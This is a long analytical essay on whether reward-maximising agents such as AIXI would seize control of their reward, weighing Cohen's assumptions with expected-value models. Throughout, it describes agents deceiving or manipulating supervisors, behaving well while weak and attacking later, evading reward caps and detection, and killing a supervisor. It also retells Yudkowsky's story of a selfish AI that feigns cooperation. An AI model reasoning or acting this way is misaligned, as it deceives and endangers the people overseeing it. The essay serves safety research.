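Cohen thinks the assumption would probably fail for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. It can explain all its observations with a short hypothesis in which the world is a chess board and winning brings reward. The proximal alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell in the computer that records who has won. This takes a much longer program, so the universal prior gives it far less weight. The agent would also have trouble testing the proximal alternative, since it can only move pieces. It might conceivably use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching, but it would have no reason to suppose that anyone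 was watching.

If an agent's job in the physical world involves computers, cameras and people, however, its model already contains them. The proximal hypothesis then only has to refer to one of the objects in the model, so the extra length may be small. Cohen expects developers to start many advanced agents with ready-made models of the world, which would make the proximal hypothesis even easier to express.

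Developers could try to keep their agents in small artificial worlds. Some useful problems fit into one, such as AlphaTensor's search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen replies that people choose these worlds today because they can see which small problems have valuable solutions, and that a very advanced agent would be better than people at finding such problems. Anyone with a goal in the real world would then have less reason to confine the agent. This prediction would be wrong if developers or governments valued the safety of a confined agent more than the convenience of an unconfined one.

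Cohen also argues more generally that an agent which rejected the proximal hypothesis without evidence would probably reject many other hypotheses that people find reasonable, and would be less competent as a result. This argument is weakened by the possibility that a designer could build in a bias against the proximal hypothesis alone. One of the interviewers made a similar suggestion, which was to put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signal that the resulting rewards are not real. Cohen answered that the signal would have to reach the agent physically, perhaps through a button, so the proximal hypothesis could be revised to "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". But he conceded that this version is more complex while the distal hypothesis is unchanged, and that enough revisions like this might make the proximal hypothesis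 too complex to be worth considering. He said he would like people to investigate whether this could work. His essay gives a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of the agents in question, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

### Whether a test is cheap

Assumption 4, that the agent gives up little by running a test, seems easy to satisfy in the box example, since holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera takes a few seconds. Cohen argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks the agent would have to give up a lot, because they are claiming that no easier test exists, and a very advanced agent would have a vast number of ways to try. The assumption is doubtful when the agent has a short horizon, because the test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

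In practice, the supervisor's mistakes may provide the test without any effort from the agent. Suppose the cleaning robot can see both the floor and the button, and its supervisor gives the wrong response on one step in a hundred, pressing for a dirty floor or failing to press for a clean one. The proximal hypothesis predicts every reward correctly from the position of the button. The distal hypothesis can account for the mistakes only as noise, so it loses on average about 0.08 bits of support per step. An initial advantage of 20 bits, or about a million to one, would be gone after about 250 steps.

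These mistakes give the robot evidence that deceiving the supervisor would work, but no evidence about whether pressing the button itself would. If she pressed it because dust under the rug had fooled her, the history still fits the hypothesis that reward depends on her believing the floor is clean. To rule that out, the robot would have to see a press that did not reflect her opinion, such as when she accidentally sits on the button.

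Sometimes the agent can't test which hypothesis is true. Cohen's essay considers an agent that has stopped seeing its reward and knows it, but still tries to maximise the reward it would have received. It therefore maximises the average of its reward under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In the example of the box, it would put a 1 in front of the camera, then devote vast resources both to guarding it and to raising the number on the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an enormous reward under one hypothesis can't dominate the average. If the agent is capable enough, and the two aims don't conflict much, it can nearly achieve both. The world would then contain both people and a heavily guarded camera, which is far better for people than the outcome in the argument for harm. Cohen admits that his original argument should have listed the possibility of a test as a separate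 assumption.

### What a test is worth

The last three assumptions interact, because whether a test is worth its cost depends on the horizon and the prior together. Let the proximal hypothesis need *b* more bits than the distal one, so that its odds are about $2^{-b}$. Suppose that if it is true, control of the channel raises the agent's reward by *g* per step, and that *T* steps remain. The expected value of a decisive test is then roughly

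$$2^{-b}\times g\times T$$

If the gap is 20 bits, the odds that the proximal hypothesis is true are about one in a million. If people give the agent a reward of 0.9 per step and control would give it 1, *g* is 0.1. Over a billion steps, control would then add 100 million units of reward if the proximal hypothesis is true, so the expected value of the test is about 95 units. Over a million steps, it is about 0.1.

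If the test means going without reward for ten steps, it costs 9 units. The agent with a billion steps left should carry it out and the agent with a million should not. The break-even point is about 94 million steps. The table shows how the value of the test changes with the gap between the hypotheses:

| Extra bits in the proximal hypothesis | Value of the test over a million steps | Value over a billion steps |
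|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 98,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

Offsetting every ten extra bits takes a horizon about a thousand times as long. A designer might therefore want to complicate the proximal hypothesis, since a gap of 24 bits would be enough to make a 9-unit test not worthwhile even over a billion steps. But nobody has measured the gap for a realistic agent, and 20 bits is only an illustration. The button going down may even be easier to describe than a floor that is clean by the supervisor's standards, in which case the proximal hypothesis would be the simpler one.

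A billion steps would also take a long time. If a supervisor gives reward once a minute, a million steps take nearly two years and a billion take 1,900. If a computer gives it once a second, a billion steps take 32 years. Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the agent's life. With a discount factor of 0.999, the test in the example is worth about a ten-thousandth of a unit.

The test is also worth less if people give more generous rewards. If the agent already receives 0.999 per step, control adds only 0.001 per step, and the test over a billion steps is worth slightly less than 1 unit. This calculation ignores the chance that people will stop giving the reward, which is another reason for wanting control.

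A ceiling on reward might also help developers detect an agent that expects to seize the reward channel. Cohen considers a rule that people never give more than 0.9. Developers who could read the agent's predictions could then shut it down if it predicted rewards of 1. But he warns against training the agent to avoid triggering a shutdown, because it could then seize the channel and give itself only rewards low enough to escape detection.

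The calculation assumes that the test settles what the reward depends on, and that the agent then gains control with certainty, immediately and without losing any reward. If the agent had only one chance in ten of gaining control, and lost nothing by failing, the test over a billion steps would be worth 9.5 units, barely more than the agent loses by running it. The calculation also leaves out the risk that somebody notices the test and permanently switches the agent off. The agent would then lose 0.9 units on each of a billion steps, or 900 million units, so a chance of about one in ten million of being switched off would cancel the whole benefit. A longer horizon doesn't change this figure, because it increases the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion. With a gap of 20 bits, then, the agent needs a test that is almost completely safe. Cohen would reply that a brilliant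 agent can find one, and the agent can learn from a supervisor's mistakes without this risk, since it only has to watch.

### Approval, comparisons and demonstrations

A single number tells an agent little about what people want, but Cohen argues that richer feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. People could approve or reject each action, say which of two actions is better, or show the agent what to do. As long as the designers can't give the agent a finished model of the world, it still has to consider many hypotheses about what the feedback means, and under some of them the goal is to control the feedback's physical form.

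Suppose a person checks every action and can veto it. The agent would still gain as much from taking over the channel, but it would have to use steps that look harmless. Cohen points out that any workable plan for gaining power had to look harmless anyway. His answer would be less convincing if the plan needed even one step that no disguise could make acceptable, though the person would have to recognise that step to veto it.

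People might instead tell the agent how much good each action will do in the long run. Cohen objects that they don't know where its most inventive plans would lead. The agent would learn to take whichever action a person considered most promising, which he thinks would make it no more capable, and no safer, than an agent that imitates people. He says much the same about having people compare actions, except for the amount of data needed. This objection is at least as much about usefulness as about danger, because Cohen regards imitation as one of the safer options. Someone content with an agent of roughly human ability could accept this limitation.

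He has a sharper objection to asking people to rate imagined histories, in which they read a list of actions and observations and judge how good the world would be afterwards. The actions in one history might secretly launch other programs that gather power and keep the original agent's observations looking normal. A person reading that history would see nothing wrong and rate it highly. The agent would learn that a world is good if it looks good to someone who sees only the agent's actions and observations.

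In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches people's demonstrations and tries to infer what they were aiming at. On a distal hypothesis, the people acted to bring about good results. But their actions also reliably caused records of human behaviour to appear in the agent's memory, and on a proximal hypothesis they acted to produce those records. An agent that believed this would seize the computer to keep such records arriving. Cohen concedes that the proximal hypothesis may be less plausible from the start here than in the case of reward. It credits people with a very strange aim. If he is right, demonstrations may put assumption 3 in doubt even though the ambiguity remains.

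Comparisons add another ambiguity, which would exist even if nobody could tamper with the reward channel. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the rewards within it. If people also consider what the behaviour will lead to, the method mistakes means for ends. The paper proves that, under one model of such choices and with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward matches each state's long-run value instead of its reward.

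Their main example shows how much damage even a partial mix-up can do. An agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0, moves to a chore that gives −1 per step, then reaches a goal and returns to the ordinary state. If the goal is worth 1,000 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1% chance of success, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns an average of about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned reward assigns 50 to the chore, a twentieth of the goal's value. Under that reward, repeating the cycle earns about 10.3 per step, while staying at the chore forever earns 50. The agent therefore stays at the chore, and people get −1 per step, the worst possible result. The example requires a goal that the agent can't revisit quickly and a chore that it can repeat without limit, and many real tasks have both features.

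### Checking one report against another

Defenders of richer feedback can propose feedback that the agent can cross-check, which is a better answer than simply collecting more of it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there, which a fault or tampering may have corrupted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the sensor's reading in the shower. But the robot can get a second opinion if it can ask somebody in the kitchen, where its sensor works, whether it should stand in the shower.

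For example, an agent might know that at most one of two states is corrupt. In both states, it receives the same report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If the report were false, both states would be corrupt, so it must be true. If the agent could learn about each state only while in it, three possibilities would remain: both states are worth 0, both are worth 1, or the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1.

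Everitt and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. If at most *q* states are corrupt, and the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states, then its average loss of true reward per step falls to zero in the long run. With three corrupt states, seven sources are enough, because at least four of the seven reports about any state will be correct. Stories about human life and careful laboratory evaluations could plausibly meet the condition. Demonstrations often don't, because they mostly give information about states that people can reach from where they are.

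In one example, whenever a robot is in a particular place, it perceives a person choosing to stay there, yet the two of them leave half the time. She may like the place but be unable to stay reliably, or the robot's sensors may be misreading her while she tries to leave and succeeds only half the time. Both explanations predict the same movements. If the robot considers the sensor fault less likely, it stays there permanently, against her wishes.

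The theorem also requires an agent that aims at the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. AIXI aims at the observed reward, so if it had the same cross-checked information, it would learn more accurately which states were corrupt and go to them whenever their observed reward was higher. Everitt and colleagues also prove that, without cross-checking, even an agent that aims at the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible, even if only a few states are corrupt.

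This answer needs the limit on corruption to avoid Cohen's conclusion. If every report the agent has received was about its own delivery, every state is corrupt in the same way, and no majority vote can reveal it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without a limit the agent can't tell this situation from one with no corruption. The designers have to build the limit into the agent's starting beliefs, and an agent that starts with it has in effect ruled out the proximal hypothesis. Cross-checking therefore works by making assumption 3 false. That may be a good way to build an agent, but the feedback alone doesn't rule out the proximal hypothesis.

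*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that designers instead write a rule that calculates reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. The rule could give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. A cleaning robot would then gain nothing by covering its camera, because it would no longer know whether the floor was clean. In an unfamiliar environment, this works only if the robot's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. Cohen objects that, to write the rule, the designers would have to know what every possible series of actions and observations implied about the world, and how good that world would be. They might come close to this for a clean floor, but for the number on the magic box they would first have to say what makes a world good. They would also need to find the relevant beliefs inside the agent,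 and the proposal does not establish whether training can make those beliefs transparent.

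## Whether pleasing the humans is the simpler and better plan

Suppose the cleaning robot has concluded that its reward depends on the button. It can get presses by keeping its supervisor happy or by taking the button from her. Keeping her happy has worked thousands of times, whereas taking the button would require many steps the robot has never tried, and if it failed, it might never get another press.

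Some participants in online debates about AIXI add that, long before a machine could overpower anyone, people would have scrapped it if it took instructions too literally or surprised them. A machine that survived training would therefore have learned to show people its plans and to ask before doing anything they might dislike. The usual reply is that a reward maximiser would do all of this while it was weak, because asking permission would then be its best way of avoiding lost reward, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

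The case for pleasing the humans consists of two separate claims, that pleasing them is the simpler plan and that it brings more reward once the agent accounts for the risk of a takeover.

### AIXI prefers simple hypotheses, not simple plans

AIXI's strong preference for simplicity applies to environments, not plans. The only simplicity term in its rule is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where the program *q* describes the environment. *I dream of AIXI* compares this preference to string theorists' hope for a single compact theory of the universe. The preference gives AIXI no reason to choose only simple plans, just as trusting the shortest equations gives a physicist no reason to build only simple machines.

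AIXI calculates the expected reward of every possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest, regardless of its length. Suppose that "mop the floor every morning" takes 50 bits to write down and a plan for seizing the button takes 50,000. If the expected number of presses is 900,000 from mopping and 900,001 from seizing the button, AIXI seizes the button.

A simple hypothesis can also imply that a complicated plan is best. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the best play from a given position may take dozens of moves and be impossible to summarise. Similarly, a short and accurate description of the house, the button and the supervisor might imply that the robot's best plan is to spend a hundred steps getting at the wire.

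The robot's long record of pleasing the humans doesn't help much either, since it fits hypotheses on which seizing the button would work just as well. AIXI has no habits to hold it back, so it would stop pleasing the humans if another plan offered one more expected press.

### Where a plan's simplicity does count

An agent that people could run can't compare every plan. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{100}$ sequences of a hundred actions. The agent has to search in some order and stop early, so it is more likely to find plans that come early in that order.

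People disagree about how tight this limit would be. In the mailing-list discussion *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one contributor points to the overhead of trying every other possible program before reaching the best one. Another thinks the computation required could grow slowly enough in practice for human-level AI to run on silicon chips, although it would eventually grow steeply.

A limited search favours pleasing the humans only if it finds the plans that do so before the others, and it may not. "Tape the button down" is a shorter instruction than "clean the floor to her standards". Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won a naval war game tournament in 1981 by exploiting the letter of the rules, and won again the next year after the organisers had rewritten them. Its search was very limited by current standards, but it still didn't produce the kind of fleet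 people had in mind.

Also, only a fairly poor search would miss the idea of taking the button. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that people can easily see how tampering would bring an agent more reward, and finds no reason in principle why an advanced learner could not see it too. Working out how to tamper safely is harder, and a search too limited to do that might still protect people.

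AIXItl, Hutter's bounded variant, sets a maximum length for its candidate programs but doesn't prefer the shorter ones. If the limit is 100 bits, AIXItl treats a program of 90 bits the same as one of 10, and follows whichever program gives the highest estimate of reward. The limit might exclude every program capable of seizing the button, but it might equally exclude every program capable of pleasing the supervisor, which requires some model of her tastes. A short program can also work out a long plan if it has enough time, as chess programs do.

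AIXItl's requirement of a proof that each program's estimates aren't inflated may matter more. Suppose a program that keeps mopping can guarantee an estimate of 0.9 per step, while a program that seizes the button would actually do better but can guarantee only 0.5. AIXItl would keep mopping. This protects the supervisor only as long as it is harder to prove things about takeovers than about housework, which seems plausible, but nobody has shown it.

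Training is a better reason to expect simple behaviour. Most learning algorithms change an agent's behaviour gradually, strengthening whatever has brought reward so far. Mopping brings reward from the first day, but a takeover brings none until it is finished. Suppose the robot has ten possible actions and chooses one at random on a tenth of its steps. It then takes a particular action outside its habits about once in a hundred steps, and a particular sequence of five about once in ten billion tries. At one step per second, that many tries would take more than 300 years. A robot that learned only from such accidents would never find a takeover that needed a hundred correct steps.

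One participant in the debates described a robot arm that people reward for writing prime numbers on a blackboard. The arm learns to predict its reward by checking the board for primes, then chooses the actions for which it predicts the most reward. Pressing the reward button puts no primes on the board, so the arm predicts no reward from pressing it. The arm might ask people not to push it against the button, because the unexpected reward would change what it had learned to aim at. Another participant replied that if the arm is still learning when it accidentally hits the button, it will start to value pressing it.

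The two positions are compatible. The arm may write primes for years, and the accident may never happen if the button is out of reach. But the example assumes that the arm cannot work out in advance where its reward comes from. An agent that can predict the effects of actions it has never taken can discover this without an accident. People would then get little protection from pleasing being the simpler plan, and would have to rely on the second claim, that pleasing earns more reward.

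### When an attempt is worth the risk

AIXI's rule accounts for risk because it averages over possible outcomes. A simple model shows how much difference risk makes. Suppose reward ranges from 0 to 1 per step, the agent's horizon is *H* steps, and pleasing people earns an average reward of *a* per step. Pleasing people then yields *aH* in total.

An attempt to seize control takes *k* steps, during which the agent receives nothing. With probability *p* it succeeds, and the agent then gets 1 on each of the remaining *H* − *k* steps. Otherwise people switch the agent off and it gets nothing more. The attempt therefore yields *p*(*H* − *k*) on average, which is more than *aH* when

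$$p\left(1-\frac{k}{H}\right)>a$$

Suppose people give the robot 0.9 per step and an attempt takes 100 steps. If its horizon is 1,000 steps, the attempt uses up a tenth of it. Even certain success would then earn only 900 units, the same as pleasing people throughout, so no probability of success *p* is high enough to justify the attempt. With a horizon of 1,000,000 steps, the lost steps hardly matter, and the attempt is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.9001.

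The threshold can never fall below *a*, however far ahead the agent looks. A longer horizon raises what the agent could gain and what it could lose in the same proportion, so the common argument for peace, that an agent with a long horizon has more to lose, is incomplete. Looking further ahead makes the preparation matter less, but the risk matters as much as before. A robot with a 70% chance of success and an income of 0.9 should leave the button alone whether it has a thousand steps left or a trillion.

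For an agent that discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, $\gamma^k$ replaces 1 − *k*/*H*. With γ = 0.999, the robot needs a 99.5% chance of success. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for only 37% as much as an immediate one, so the robot won't try even if success is certain.

The model also explains why some results about AIXI sound more definite than the argument about humans. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states that AIXI eventually degenerates into reward hijacking, citing Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Once an agent is sure what the box does, it can start using it in one action, and nobody can take it away. In effect, *k* is 0 and *p* is 1, so the box is better than any rate of reward below the maximum. Both numbers are less favourable to the agent when a supervisor can defend her button.

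However, in the model an agent that fails loses all future reward, and people might be more forgiving. If they repair the robot after a failed attempt and give it a reward of 0.8 per step from then on, the robot with the long horizon needs only an even chance of success. If they keep giving it 0.9, almost any chance is enough.

### Stingy and generous supervisors

The supervisor has some control over *a*, because she decides how much reward satisfactory work earns. If an attempt takes 100 steps, the probability of success has to exceed these values:

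| Average reward from pleasing | Horizon of 1,000 steps | Horizon of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.11% | 10.00% |
| 0.5 | 55.56% | 50.01% |
| 0.9 | never worthwhile | 90.01% |
| 0.99 | never worthwhile | 99.01% |
| 0.999 | never worthwhile | 99.91% |

A supervisor who rarely gives rewards takes a large risk. If she presses the reward button on one step in ten, a robot with a long horizon does better by attacking, even if its estimated chance of failure is nearly 90%.

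A supervisor can give high rewards and still teach the robot. She could give 0.99 for a dirty floor and 1 for a clean one. AIXI maximizes its total reward, so it would still clean for the extra 0.01, but it would risk those rewards on an attack only if it were more than 99% sure of success. Practical learners might struggle to detect a difference of 0.01 among other variations in their reward. And if the supervisor gives 0.99 even when the robot does nothing useful, the robot can prepare an attack while losing little reward.

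Rewarding the agent generously also conflicts with Cohen's idea of capping reward at 0.9 so that the agent's predictions would reveal a plan to seize control. Under the cap, the agent could still gain a tenth of the maximum reward by seizing control. A developer who adopted the cap would therefore give the agent a stronger motive to seize control in exchange for a better chance of detecting such a plan.

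Even a high reward per step adds up to little if people soon replace the robot. Suppose it has a horizon of a million steps but expects its supervisor to retire it after about 10,000. At 0.9 units per step, pleasing the supervisor would then earn it only about 9,000 units. Successfully seizing control would earn it nearly a million, so the robot should try if its chance of success is above about 0.9%. Developers do retire their systems, and the expected retirement date could matter more to an agent of this kind than the size of the reward.

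### Pleasing now and seizing later

So far the robot has had to choose once and for all. But it can go on pleasing its supervisor while its chances improve, and then seize the button. If it waits *w* steps and its chance of success by then is $p_w$, its expected total is

$$aw+p_w(H-w-k)$$

Suppose a robot has a million steps ahead of it and an income of 0.9, and an attempt takes 100 steps. The attempt has a 50% chance of success now and will have a 99% chance after 100,000 steps, because by then the robot will know the house better and the supervisor will have stopped watching it.

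| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Seize the button now | 499,950 |
| Please the supervisor for life | 900,000 |
| Please her for 100,000 steps, then seize the button | 980,901 |

For those 100,000 steps, the robot behaves exactly like one that intends to please its supervisor for life, so an observer would see no sign of trouble. If an agent plans ahead and expects to grow stronger, its good behavior now is therefore poor evidence that it will keep pleasing its supervisor later.

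A robot whose chance of success has passed *a* may still wait. If its chance is now 95% and 900,000 steps remain, it loses about 0.05 units for each further step it spends pleasing the humans instead of controlling the button. Waiting is still better as long as each step raises its chance of success by more than about six in a hundred million. An agent with a long horizon would therefore tend to behave well for a long time and attack only when it was very likely to win.

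The case for peace is much harder to defend if the robot can wait to attack. Its chance of success then has to stay at or below the threshold for almost its whole life, not just today. The exception is the very end, because a robot with a known lifetime and an income of 0.9 gains nothing by starting a 100-step attempt with 1,000 steps or fewer to go.

But waiting is also risky. The supervisor may learn what the robot is planning, improve the lock or buy a newer robot. If people become more careful at least as fast as the robot becomes more capable, the robot never gets a good chance to act. Waiting might also change an agent that learns by strengthening its habits, since a hundred thousand steps of mopping could leave it with no tendency to do anything but mop. AIXI can't change in this way, so whether the reply applies to a real system depends on how that system learned.

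### Whether a successful plan exists

The argument now depends entirely on *p*. Two of Cohen's six assumptions affect *p*. Under Assumption 5, a successful plan probably exists unless a theoretical argument rules one out.

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* gives a 15% chance that this assumption fails for at least a tenth of the very advanced agents that careless developers run. Its example of a failure is an agent sealed in a room with its human operator until a task is over, with tripwires that end the task if anything threatens the seal. It suggests there could be theoretical arguments that such an agent can't interfere with its reward, but predicts that few developers will go to this trouble unless the law requires it.

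Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* offers some support for the assumption. Where perfect play is out of reach, a weaker player can't predict exactly what a stronger one will do, because anyone who could always predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as it does. People can still become more confident that the computer will win as they become more confident of its strength. So if the supervisor can't think of a way for the robot to get past her, that is only weak evidence that no way exists.

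But the existence of a successful plan doesn't make *p* high. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations and an alarm that goes off after three wrong attempts. A plan that opens it exists, but a thief who knows nothing about the combination has only three chances in a million of finding it. The robot needs to identify a plan and be more than 90% sure that it will work, without practising the dangerous parts. Assumption 5 doesn't give it that knowledge, which would have to come from its skill at modelling the house and the people in it.

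### Whether the more capable agent would win

Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent would be likely to win. Cohen gives only a 5% chance that this fails for even 1% of such agents. He is this confident partly because he defines a "dangerously advanced" AI as one capable of taking over the world, so he says the assumption amounts to the claim that this concept is coherent.

If an agent counts as sufficiently advanced only when it can win, its high value of *p* follows from the definition, which makes the assumption safer but less informative. It remains uncertain whether anyone will build such an agent and what agents will do before they reach that level. The calculation about waiting suggests that they would please people until then.

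An agent's advantage over humans has to be in the relevant skills. An agent that designs drugs better than any human could still lose a struggle over a power supply. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* lists persuasion, manipulation, delegation, coalition building, and the ability to plan and acquire resources over several years. It argues that existential risk from AI will not begin until agents match people at such skills, and will probably begin soon after they do.

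A material advantage at the start can also make up for a huge difference in skill. One amateur chess player played Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, with one of its rooks removed. He drew after about twenty games and won after about thirty more. In a conflict with a powerful agent, people would start with nearly all the weapons, buildings and electricity. But the amateur learned from dozens of games he didn't win, and people who lost control of such an agent might not get a second try.

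In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) tries to show mathematically that a superhuman opponent is impossible. He uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Each time a player continues, the total prize grows, but whoever stops takes the larger share. Players who reason strictly backward from the last turn stop at once, because each expects the other to stop at the next turn. In experiments, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn more as a result.

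Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that beats a representative human at some game, never loses to that human at any game, and never plays worse than an average person. He assumes that the human can read the AI's source code and so knows its strategy, that the human always gives the best reply to that strategy, and that the AI can't predict the human's mind. In a game that either player can stop, an AI that stops at once does worse than an average person. If it continues, the human can work out the best moment to stop and beat it. Either way, the AI isn't superhuman by his definition.

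Ismail accepts that the proof fails if any of its three assumptions fails, and at least two of them fail here. The agent in this debate predicts its supervisor well, and nobody can run AIXI to find out what it will do next. The agent also needs only more reward than it would otherwise have had, not a higher score than hers. The theorem is still a useful reminder that being able to predict an opponent can matter more than general ability. It suggests that supervisors would benefit from being able to read the agent's plans and from being hard for it to predict.

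### Manipulation as a cheap alternative

A robot that finds it too risky to seize control of its reward can still raise that reward by manipulating its supervisor. She keeps pressing the button willingly, so the robot is still pleasing her if pleasing her means getting her approval. Manipulation usually loses the robot less reward than seizing control would, because it takes few unrewarded steps and people punish failed attempts less severely.

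For example, suppose honest cleaning brings a reward of 0.9 per step, and a successful lie about the robot's work raises this to 0.97. If the supervisor sees through the lie, she trusts the robot less and gives it only 0.85 per step from then on. Over a long horizon, lying is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 42%, while seizing the button would require a chance of at least 90%. So over a wide range of ability, the robot should manipulate her but not seize the button.

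*Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads* describes how a trained model called Alex might influence the people who score its work. Alex might produce what look like routine instructions telling contractors to enter a "thumbs up" to show that they are paying attention. It might alter the scoring software so that a "thumbs down" counts as a "thumbs up", or bribe an employee with ideas that would win him a promotion. The appendices treat these as more speculative than softer ways of playing to people's biases, since people would see them as more blatant violations. This fits the calculation, in which an action that is only mildly punished is attractive at much lower odds of success.

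The success rate of serious manipulation is hard to estimate. Cohen cites a role-playing experiment from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade people playing its operators to give him more access to the world. The operators had been sure that nothing he said would persuade them, but two out of three gave in. Three games are a very small sample, and the operators knew that no real machine was involved. Still, the result shows that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion doesn't reliably predict whether they will.

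Manipulation can make a later seizure less likely. A robot that has raised its reward to 0.97 by lying should risk an attack only if its chance of success is above 97%. A supervisor the robot constantly deceives might therefore be safer from violence than one who rewards only honest work. She would still be worse off than she believed, perhaps seriously if the lies concerned her health or money.

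Manipulation can also make a takeover easier, because a supervisor who trusts the robot completely may give it her keys, her passwords and the job of checking the lock on the button. If this raises the robot's chance of a successful takeover faster than it raises the reward she gives it, manipulation becomes a stage in the takeover. People looking for warning signs would then have more reason to worry about lies that gain the robot access than about lies that only gain it praise.

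### The demand for a proof

In online debates of the early 2010s, some sceptics asked for a mathematical proof that AIXI would do harm. They argued that because AIXI has an exact definition, people who had warned about it for years should be able to derive the disaster instead of describing it in English. One sceptic said that such a proof would immediately change his mind. Another participant replied that proving AIXI's behaviour undesirable would require a formal definition of what people want, which is the hardest part of the problem. The sceptic regarded this reply as an excuse.

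He had a point, because a proof of harm needs only a model in which the supervisor can live or die, not a complete theory of human values. Suppose the robot has a million steps left and an income of 0.9, and a successful seizure kills the supervisor. If the attempt takes 100 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, a robot that knows this expects 949,905 units from attacking and 900,000 from pleasing her. It therefore provably attacks, and kills her in 95 cases out of 100. If the attempt succeeds only 85% of the time, the robot expects 849,915 units from attacking and provably leaves her alone.

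The sceptics also asked, more narrowly, to be shown whether AIXI distinguishes a reward it has faked from one it has earned. Its rule adds up the rewards it receives regardless of their source, so it treats equal rewards the same. One defender of the argument for harm concluded that AIXI would rewire its own inputs whenever it could raise its reward by doing so. A critic objected that AIXI's formal model has no "change the input wires" action. Ring and Orseau answered by adding one to the model, although the action they added harms nobody.

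People can agree that the problem is real without a general proof. In a newsgroup exchange about work on reward maximisers (Welch and Tyler, 2011), Welch could think of many ways to reduce the impact of wireheading, but no way to create an intelligence with no potential for it.

Nobody has proved which model describes an agent in the real world. That depends on *p*, *a*, *k* and *H*, and on how *p* changes while the agent waits. No theorem about AIXI gives these numbers, because they depend on buildings, weapons, people and the abilities of machines that nobody has built. The lack of a proof counts equally against anyone who says that AIXI would certainly be harmless. One sceptic in the same debates considered sketching a proof that it would be, but went no further.

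## Whether teaching by reward could produce an agent that benefits its teachers

A supervisor who wants the robot to benefit her, and not merely to please her, could try rewarding it whenever it helps somebody and letting it learn from experience what helping involves. In February 2003, Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI system called Novamente, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether the results of this kind of training would last.

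### Learning values from experience

Goertzel thought people would learn how to make an AI moral mainly by working with real systems. He accepted that this might require a systematic theory rather than an informal one, but he expected to find that out through experiments. He doubted that mathematical theory would be much use until it developed alongside practical work.

Goertzel (2002) described a way to teach Novamente to value happy people. The system had a component called a PleasureNode, and its simplest goal was to increase this component's satisfaction. Some sources of pleasure were easy to build in, such as creating new patterns or knowing a wide variety of them. The happiness of other beings was harder, because a young system would have no concept of happiness to connect to its pleasure. Goertzel therefore wanted teachers to have a direct way to raise the system's pleasure. If they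 used it repeatedly when the system was among happy people, and its senses were good enough to recognise them, the system would learn that happy people were valuable.

The teachers raise the agent's pleasure directly with a reward button, so the agent can't tell from the lessons whether its pleasure depends on people being happy or on the button. Goertzel called it "anybody's guess" whether a system would keep its original values after rewriting itself many times, and he thought taught values were less likely to last than built-in ones.

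The built-in pleasures also make the system less dependent on its teachers. Suppose it gets 0.6 units of pleasure per step from finding patterns and 0.3 from its teachers. If the teachers switch it off after a failed attempt to seize the mechanism, an attempt needs a 90% chance of success to be worthwhile, ignoring the time the attempt takes. If they only stop giving pleasure, the system keeps its 0.6, and a 75% chance is enough.

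### The selfish pupil

Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only at a linear rate. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. The AI relies on him for most of its information, so it behaves well, as his theory predicts.

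In Yudkowsky's story, the AI later becomes intelligent enough to see that he is wrong on both points. He has also had to teach it about deception to explain why selfish agents should cooperate. The AI invents a plausible theory of how humans and AIs will grow rich together, and presents it as what it currently believes. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with making proteins. Within a year it has turned the whole solar system into computing machinery.

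As long as the AI needs the programmer, its selfishness leads it to behave just as his theory predicts, so he sees no warning in its behaviour. The AI is making the same calculation about waiting that was described earlier, and the programmer's mistaken theory is a further reason why nobody looks more closely.

The pupil's dependence on its teachers adds one more quantity to that calculation. As before, *a* is the average reward per step from cooperating and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let *c* be the average reward the agent could get after removing people from control. If preparation takes little time and failure ends all reward, an attempt is worthwhile when

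$$p\,c>a$$

The previous calculations set *c* to 1, which assumes that the agent can manage without people. If only people can repair its power supply, *c* might be 0.6. An agent that earns 0.9 by cooperating would then leave them in control even if an attack were certain to succeed. Once machines can do the repairs and *c* rises to 0.95, the agent would do better to attack if its chance of success is above about 95%.

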